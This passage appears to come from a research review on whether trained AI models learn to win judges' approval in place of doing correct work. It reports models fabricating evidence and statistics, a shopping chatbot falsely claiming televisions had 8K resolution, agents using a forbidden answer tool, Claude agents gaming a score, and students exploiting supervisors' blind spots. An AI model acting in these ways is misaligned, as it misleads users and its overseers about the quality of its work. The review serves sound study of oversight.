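Wang and Huang also argue that giving agents more tools makes this worse, because the judge may need to check how each pair of tools interacts. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who added five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of these aspects with 10 tools, but at most 10% with 100.

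These figures depend on each check covering only one aspect, but a single test of the finished product can cover many interactions at once. The model also assumes that effort on one aspect doesn't help the others. In practice, making a program work is often the easiest way to get it to pass a good set of tests.

### Outcomes that come after the verdict

Lang and colleagues assume that the judge's observations depend only on the state of the computer, so the agent can't tell the judge that the installation worked. A chatbot can make such claims, and it can also change what the judge expects to happen next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the judge rates advice before seeing the results of following it.

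They trained language models to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper could not. A larger model played the shopper, chose whether to buy something and rated the advice. The true value of the advice was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature that the shopper needed. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

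When the judge rated the advice straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction while the true value fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three on offer did. Liang and colleagues then let the judge see a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, and both the ratings and the true value rose. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the judge's expectations.

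The chatbot's false claim that two of the televisions were suitable was more pleasing than the truth, which was that none were. It saved little work, since the chatbot could find the correct answer in its table. Hiding CUDA errors similarly saves the agent no effort, because the agent attempts the same installation either way. In both cases, training favors the worse behavior because it earns more approval, even though it isn't noticeably easier.

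In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, winning approval was easier than doing the task properly. Their agents had to answer questions by searching for information, but they also had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. Three small models used the tool less than 1% of the time before training and almost every time afterward, though habit alone could explain the increase.

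### Harm and hiding without approval-seeking

An overly trusting judge can let harm through even if the agent has the same goals as the judge. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to lift an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse, but the human operator can't see this and puts the risk at 30%. The operator values a safe lift at 430 and a collapse at −840, so the lift appears to have an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. The operator would allow the lift at any perceived risk below about 34%.

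The robot could ask the operator to check, which would lower the payoff by 100. But if the operator doesn't take the request as a warning, they will approve the lift anyway, and asking only wastes time. The robot therefore goes ahead, and the shelf collapses. The operator's estimate of 30% corresponds to the judge's suspicion in the CUDA example, and the 34% cut-off corresponds to the threshold 5/(5 + r). However, the robot gains no approval from the operator's mistake. Agreeing that the robot asks only when it has found a danger would fix the problem, because the operator would know from the request to stop the lift.

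An agent may also have good reasons to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the human may interfere with what the human sees, sometimes because that is how it can communicate what it knows. For instance, an installer might discard a thousand harmless warnings so that the user notices the one that matters. A missing error message is therefore weak evidence of approval-seeking unless the user would have wanted to see it.

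### What the theory leaves out

Lang and colleagues compare policies that are already optimal, either for the true return or for the apparent one. They don't consider how much computation each policy takes, how long its description is or how many examples an agent needs to learn it. Like the theorems of Friedl and colleagues, the theory therefore can't establish that winning approval is easier than doing good work, or that training would find the approval-winning policy first. In overjustification, winning approval even takes extra effort, because the agent has to produce a detailed log.

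Under these formulas, an agent has less to gain from hiding errors as it improves, because hiding gains approval only when an installation fails. The average advantage of hiding is (1 − p)[5 − h(5 + r)]. With r = 1 and h = 0.5, this is 1.8 points for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time and 0.2 points for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

However, that agent would gain even more approval by becoming competent. Raising its success rate from 10% to 90% would add 12 points of apparent return if it showed its errors and 10.4 if it hid them, so hiding errors only slightly weakens the incentive to improve. An agent might still start hiding errors first, because adding a few characters to a command is a much smaller change than learning to install difficult software. Lang and colleagues hold the success rate fixed, so determining which happens first would require a model of how quickly training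 changes each behavior.

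## Timed human judges of answers and programs

Lang and colleagues assume in their theory that the judge weighs every explanation of a log correctly, but real judges are people with little time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such people's verdicts change when RLHF trains a model to win approval. It was the most direct early test of whether approval can rise while competence stays the same.

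Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reading task and another on a programming task. The reading questions come from the QuALITY data set, and each concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) on average. The model chooses between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and writes an argument for its choice. In the programming task, from the benchmark APPS, the model writes a Python program that solves an algorithmic problem. The reading model was Llama 2 and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. Both learned to imitate good examples before RLHF began.

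### The true, human and training rewards

The true reward is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. For reading questions, three to five people without a time limit had decided the correct answer. For programming, a program was correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem. The human reward is 1 if a judge with a time limit thinks the output is correct. The training reward is computed automatically and used in place of the human reward during RLHF.

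Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

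People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions from each data set, without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The 35 reading judges had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. An ordinary adult would need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so these judges had time to read only part of the passage. The 10 programming judges, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per question and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had dropped applicants who were careless or agreed with everything, so these judges were probably more careful than most people who rate chatbots.

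### More approval for the same work

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but the judges approved more of them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
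| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

The table also shows how much each kind of error changed. If correctness stays exactly the same, the rise in approval equals the increase in wrongly approved outputs minus the increase in wrongly rejected ones, and the rise in the error rate equals the sum of the two increases. For programming, wrongly approved programs must therefore account for nearly all of the change, growing by about 14 percentage points of all outputs. With the task-specific reward model, wrongly approved answers grew by about 11 points and wrongly rejected ones by about 5. In all three cases, the judges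 overrated more outputs and approval rose, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most judges, not just a few gullible ones. They rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, although with only ten programmers the last result is barely significant.

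The judges' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments often included irrelevant, fabricated evidence, or began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments supported the same answer throughout, and the fabricated evidence was more convincing. Its argument on a question about open-access journals included invented economic statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree.

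After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one pair of wrong programs, the version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the later version only 26.8%. Judges easily found the error in the earlier program because the relevant check was in a separate function. They couldn't follow the later program's nested loops, so they relied on their own tests, all of which the program passed.

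### Two tests that predict a programmer's verdict

Wen and colleagues based the training reward for programs on a pilot study, in which judges wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate the judges, the researchers ranked the benchmark's tests by how many of the pre-RLHF model's programs passed them, and rewarded a program for passing the two easiest. They later compared this rule with the judges' verdicts.

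| Predictor of a judge's verdict | Correlation with the verdict |
|---|---|
| Another judge's verdict | 0.63 |
| Whether the program passes the two simplest tests | 0.59 |
| Whether the program is correct | 0.49 |

Someone who ran two easy tests on each program would predict these judges' verdicts better than someone who knew for certain which programs were correct. The tests also take only two runs of the program, while establishing correctness takes about 34 runs or a careful analysis.

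However, the rule is further from a perfect prediction than comparing 0.59 with 0.63 suggests. If judges differ only through independent noise, the correlation between two of them equals the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from what they have in common, so about 63% of the variation would be predictable. The rule's two tests account for 35% (0.59²), and correctness accounts for 24% (0.49²). The rule would therefore explain a little over half of the variation that a perfect model of the typical judge could. Much of its success also overlaps with correctness, since a correct program passes the easy tests too.

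The researchers could also work out the rule more easily than the model could, because they had the benchmark's tests and a pilot study, while the model had only its rewards. To predict a verdict, the model would have had to learn from those rewards that verdicts depended on easy inputs.

The model didn't need such a prediction to win approval. The two tests were chosen to be the ones it already passed most often, so a wrong program that earned the full reward was always close to what it was already writing. After RLHF, some of its wrong programs also passed all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, which the model had never seen in training. Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict the judges' tests. A simpler explanation is that it had a habit of getting the easy cases right, since a program that handles small inputs correctly will pass most tests with small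 inputs, whoever writes them.

### Rewarding correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true reward. They rewarded the reading model for choosing the correct answer and the programming model for passing every test. People judged 160 of the 250 questions for each task.

Correctness rose, and the judges approved wrong outputs much less often than they did after training on the stand-in rewards. The misleading outputs were therefore due to flaws in the training reward, not to reinforcement learning itself.

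Better work did not reliably win more approval, though. Overall approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on the answer, so training did not push the model to improve its arguments. Judges found the arguments unconvincing and often marked themselves unsure, which counted as a rejection. A judge with three minutes can find it harder to approve a correct answer with a weak argument than a wrong answer with a good one. In the programming task, judges became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

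### Could the model see the passage?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model trained to answer questions about stories had rarely seen enough of the story to do so. During training, the code cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although the model could handle 4,096. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

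Neither the reward models nor the policy received the passage. The original paper's main text omits this, but a table in its appendix lists each model's inputs, and the passage is not among them.

On about seven questions in eight, the model could only guess, and no reward model could distinguish a good guess from a bad one, so training could teach it little except how to argue persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already chose B for 88.5% of questions before RLHF.

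The word "almost" is needed because correctness rose in the control. If the control used the same shortened passages, the model must have learned something from the questions, the answer options and the opening of each story.

The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models lacked the passage because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. This is convincing for the reward models, but it doesn't affect the final evaluation, where the human judges did have the passage.

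Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version that used the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy ended up not much better than guessing, so most of the gain came from giving the models the full passage.

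In the reading experiment, the model usually had no way to find the right answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether winning approval is easier to learn than answering correctly when both are possible. In the repaired version, where both were possible, training mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

The re-analysis is also limited, since it covers only one of the three setups and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They count training as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the training reward rises, and with the shortened passages and newer model, accuracy no longer fell. But human approval can rise while accuracy stays level, as it did in the original study. Only human judges could determine whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong in the repaired version had become more convincing.

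### What remains of the programming result

The programming experiment had similar but milder faults. Chandna and colleagues found that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They point out that the limit may have pushed the model towards denser programs, which would explain some of the loss of readability without any effect on the judges' approval during training.

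Even so, most of the descriptions were complete, so the model could have earned its reward by writing correct programs. But it had little reason to, because a program that passed two easy tests earned the same reward as one that passed all 34. This is good evidence for the first two premises of the argument for approval-seeking, that the judge approves some bad work and that the model can find such work more easily than good work. It is weaker evidence that the model chose its programs by thinking about the judge.

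Zhang's later experiment also trained small models on a few tests per problem, but false positives did not become a larger share of the approved programs. Wen and colleagues used harder problems, from APPS, and deliberately picked the easiest tests. Both differences make it easier for a program to pass without being correct.

The correlations describe how people judge programs in ten minutes, so they don't depend on the training faults.

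### Stronger models and ordinary training

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied training that doesn't withhold the necessary information. It followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through the usual post-training stages. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but readers did not get better at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

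Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made Tulu's wrong answers harder to detect. On those mathematics problems, readers had accepted some wrong answers when they saw only the answer. Zhu and colleagues measured how many of these the readers rejected after seeing the reasoning. The readers rejected 71.7% of those Tulu gave after learning to imitate good examples, and 60.2% of those it gave after direct preference optimization. Competence and persuasiveness can therefore grow together as a model trains, much as Zhou and colleagues found when they compared weak models with strong ones.

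Most of the readers in that study were AI models. Zhu and colleagues checked them against 19 students and found moderate agreement. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning, so the reasoning mattered little to people who could solve the problems themselves.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high school graduates judge DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw four correct answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

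| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5, so it carried some information. This supports a milder conclusion than theirs, which is that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. With 25 people in each group, the smaller differences could also be due to chance. Only adding arguments on both sides clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample.

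Explanations can help a lot when people can follow them. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) correctly answered 48.5% of questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, when they saw only a model's answer, and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. The model alone answered 60% correctly. Even with explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the model's wrong answers.

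The models in these two studies were not trained on the participants' verdicts, so nothing had favored errors that those people miss. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did train models to change people's minds, and tested them in conversations with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. This training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and their factual accuracy fell. The study measured agreement with a political position rather than verdicts on quality, but the direction of the result matches what Wen and colleagues found.

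### Giving judges more to go on

If wrong answers win approval because judges can't check them, better-informed judges should approve fewer of them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about science, logic and probability that people usually find hard. Participants discussed each question for up to five minutes with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

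When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Jones and colleagues regard the two as equally persuasive. Being right therefore gave an assistant almost no advantage in persuading participants unless they later learned the correct answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

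Liang and colleagues found something similar among people who got shopping advice from an RLHF-trained chatbot. Participants' satisfaction right after the conversation had no detectable correlation with the true value of the advice, and it fell once they saw the outcome.

Often nobody can show the judge an outcome in time, but a second model can argue the other side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single AI adviser, and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate. The single adviser resembles the reading task of Wen and colleagues, where the judge also gets an argument for only one answer.

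Debate seems to help people more than it helps AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people who followed debates about scientific and technological discoveries improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker AI models in the same role did not correct their judgments.

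## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

Comparing learning a task with learning a judge's verdicts requires a model that can do the task and a judge that makes mistakes. In the timed reading experiment, the model usually saw too little of the story to answer correctly. Weak-to-strong experiments meet both requirements by training a capable model (the student) on labels from a less capable one (the supervisor), which acts as the judge. A student that learned only to predict the supervisor's labels would repeat its mistakes, while one that learned the task would correct them.

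### How much of the gap students recover

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of a data set and had it label the other half, then trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers, to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

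PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that labeled 56.6% of photographs correctly. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. The student therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, a PGR of 41.5%. It had learned to represent images without seeing any class labels, so it can't have learned the correct labels beforehand.

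The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | What the student predicts | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language data sets | The answer to a yes-or-no question | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
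| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The student models beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, so they weren't only learning to predict their supervisors' labels. But in chess, some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did with no puzzle training.

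In the reward-modeling task, the correct answer is a human verdict. The student had to learn what people prefer from a smaller model's predictions, and it ended up predicting those preferences little better than the smaller model did. This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining gives a model a ready-made ability to predict what people will approve. But the ability may have been present and hard to bring out. When Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without labels showing which replies people preferred, the PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points.

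### The task first, the mistakes later

A student model can outperform its supervisor and still copy many of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 80. At least 10 of those 80 shared answers must be wrong, because the supervisor gave only 70 correct answers. Burns and colleagues found that the rate at which students agreed with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students had learned some of the errors.

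They learned these errors late. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modeling, compared with training to the end. A developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

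The students learned the task before they learned to imitate their supervisor, which suggests that the supervisor's verdicts were not easier to learn than the task. This is probably because the students already knew a great deal about the tasks from pretraining, so a few labels were enough to indicate what the developers wanted. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a student has to learn from scratch.

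Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when training data are limited, since many of those errors are arbitrary relative to what the student has learned. With unlimited data, ordinary training should eventually teach the student to reproduce every error, and the PGR would fall to zero.

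*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations of why students outperform their supervisors. The student may be able to represent more than the supervisor, its training may penalize complicated rules more heavily, or its training may stop before it learns the supervisor's errors. The third explanation best fits the rise and fall in accuracy.

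Burns and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on correct answers to some of the language tasks. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% on a model that had first trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student, like a poor reporter in the SmartVault, represented information that its answers didn't use.

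### Errors that are easy to predict

How much a student copies its supervisor depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this on a set of science questions, giving the supervisor only some of a mid-sized model's activations and the student all of them. The student could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly by ignoring the extra activations. It ended up little better than its supervisor, and agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right.

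For comparison, they took the correct labels and flipped some at random, so that the labels were exactly as accurate as those in the first version. This time the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to a predictable supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the errors were added, so it had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones.

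As with the people who label the SmartVault's training data, a student is rewarded for imitating the supervisor's mistakes only when they are predictable. If the supervisor gets every chemistry question wrong, for example, the student has to give a wrong answer to match its label.

Errors can be easy to learn even when they don't come from another model. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to notice, student models learned those errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors.

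In the most extreme test, every question included an added sentence that stated the supervisor's label and asked the student what it thought. The student could then predict the label by copying it. The table shows the average PGR for ordinary training and for a method that encourages the student to trust its own answers.

| Training method | Original questions | Questions that state the supervisor's label |
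|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Training that rewards confidence | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

When the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, students learned to copy it and almost nothing else. Copying a word from the prompt is much easier than modeling a judge, so this is the worst case for imitation. But a user who states an opinion and then asks the model for its view creates much the same situation.

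Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this result for linear models. A linear student inherits the supervisors' errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases. The student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the supervisors' larger error, and 6, which is worse than the supervisors' own, when it can.

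Li and Cai also describe two possible worlds that a developer without correct answers can't tell apart. A model trained on a particular supervisor's labels does better than the supervisor in one world and worse in the other. The developer would need some correct labels to find out which world they are in.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, although this theory might seem to predict the opposite, since larger students can represent more of them. This happened because a model that can represent a rule may still not learn it in a short training run.

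### Encouraging the student to disagree

The method in the last row of the table adds a "confidence loss", which partly replaces the supervisor's label with the student's own answer. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and let ŷ be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The student then trains towards

(1 − α)w + αŷ,

where α rises from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training. For the largest students, the final value was 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student leans towards "yes". Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training strengthens the student's answer even though the supervisor disagrees.

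This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The method gives the student no new information about the truth. It works because a much stronger student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor, and the loss keeps training on the labels from gradually undoing those correct beliefs. In a few settings, the students agreed with the truth more often than with their training labels.

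When the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, presumably because it also strengthened the student's own mistakes. The method sets the cutoff for rounding so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but has no obvious equivalent for writing an essay.

Another approach is to remove doubtful labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama 3 model answer each mathematics problem ten times. They trained a larger model on the problems where the small model's answers mostly agreed. The larger model then answered the discarded problems, and they added its most consistent answers to the training data. This second step matters because strict filtering removes the hard problems, and they found that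 filtering too strictly made the larger model worse.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the PGR rose from 7.19% to 120.50%. The rise was this large partly because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, only about 5.6 percentage points according to what the published figures imply. The student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. A PGR above 100% means that the student did better than it had after training on the data set's own answers. Consistency is an imperfect guide to correctness, because a mistake that the supervisor makes ten times will pass the filter. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes an alternative, training a network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct.

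Progress since then has been fast on small models but less certain on large ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods for training a 4-billion-parameter student to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy improved by half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

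That method estimates how often the supervisor mislabels each kind of example and combines these estimates with the student's own prediction to infer the correct label. Learning about the errors a judge makes can therefore help a model do the task, as it did when Harris and colleagues described the judge to a model during training.

The agents' behavior was less reassuring. They received a score for each submission, and on the mathematics data they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. Choosing that answer raised the score without relying on the supervisor's labels or the student's abilities.

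### Students that resemble their supervisors

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether students learn more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
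| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on correct answers | 86.3% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on correct answers got right. The student answered 71.9% of these correctly, so it still copied about 28% of the supervisor's mistakes that it could have avoided. On questions where only the supervisor was right, the student was correct 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned some things from the supervisor that training on correct answers didn't teach it.

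Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisor at the start (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

If a student and its supervisor make the same mistakes, the supervisor's labels will match the student's errors. Even without modeling the supervisor, the student can then predict the supervisor's verdict by answering the question itself, and it will win approval for wrong answers that it believes.

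The same thing happens when models grade free-form answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after controlling for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, so this kind of approval may become easier to get as models improve.

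### Where the supervisor is unsure

A student may also have a second goal that conflicts with what its supervisor teaches. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer the less harmful of two replies. They created a conflict by explicitly rewarding harmful choices in one version and by also training the student to be helpful in another. They then counted the cases that the student judged correctly without the conflict but incorrectly with it.

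Some of these new errors were in cases where the student had the knowledge to answer correctly and the supervisor didn't. This happened in almost every experiment, and the share of such errors grew as the student became stronger relative to the supervisor. Yang and colleagues call this weak-to-strong deception because the student behaves well where the supervisor could detect a problem and badly where it couldn't.

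One simpler explanation is that a stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't, so even randomly placed errors would fall among them more often. Another is that the supervisor's labels are probabilities, and a label near 50% does little to counter a competing goal.

This can be worked out exactly in the version with an explicit reward for harm. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to the harmless reply, and suppose that the student can fit each example separately. Training moves a student that favors the harmful reply towards giving the harmless one a probability of w/1.5. If w is 0.9, this probability is 0.6, so the student switches to the harmless reply, but if w is 0.6, it is 0.4, and the student keeps choosing the harmful one. The student switches when w passes 0.75, which is also the threshold above which Yang and colleagues count a model as knowing the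 answer. The student would therefore misbehave where the supervisor is ignorant, even if the labels were its only information about what the supervisor knows.

The warning still matters, because a developer who relied on the supervisor's judgment would miss these errors whatever caused them. But the experiment isn't good evidence that students learn to recognize and exploit their supervisors' blind spots.

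### Predicting people

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Their students had no special practice at imitating small models, but language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including its mistakes. If those mistakes are easier to predict than a small model's, a student with human supervisors could behave more like the students that saw the label in the prompt.

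*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models predict individual people. The experiment asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. The models then tried to predict each person's second rating from the comments, the first rating, and information about the person's background and personality.

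| Model | Average difference between people's ratings and predictions | Average size of the error for each rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average was off by a statistically significant amount. Errors on individual ratings were much larger, between 0.6 and 0.9 of a step on the scale. The simulated opinions also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. When the models had to predict the first rating as well, the second ratings from all six differed systematically from the real ones.

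Averages are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a model misses each person's rating by one step, at random in either direction, its error on the average of 391 people will typically be about 0.05 of a step. GPT-5 Mini shows this effect most clearly, with the smallest error in predicting average ratings and the second-largest in predicting individual ratings.

Developers usually train a reward model on the pooled judgments of many people, so a model in training rarely needs to predict one person's judgment. Pooling largely cancels out personal quirks and leaves shared tastes. A crude rule can capture some of those tastes. For example, two easy tests predicted programmers' judgments better than correctness did.

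However, to win approval a model needs to predict the average verdict on each output, and an overall average can hide errors on individual outputs. Pohl and colleagues found that some models' errors on different topics and sets of comments canceled out. For instance, people's support for a basic income fell by about 0.4 of a step whether the survey showed them a statement for it or against it. Support among Gemini's simulated people moved by 0.54 of a step after the statement for it and barely moved after the statement against it.

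The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. For all six models, the correlation between their rankings and people's was close to zero. But people disagreed so much that even a perfect prediction of the average ranking might have matched individual people's rankings poorly.

Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can look. Suppose that in every pair of replies, 75% of people prefer the same one. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen person 75% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The reward model would predict a person's choice better than another person's choice does, even though it is wrong a quarter of the time. Its accuracy therefore means little unless we know how often people agree.

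Changing one's mind about a basic income is also different from judging a piece of work. The study gives reason to doubt that models can simulate particular people from a short description, but it doesn't show how well they can learn a group's verdicts from thousands of examples.

### What is true and what sounds true

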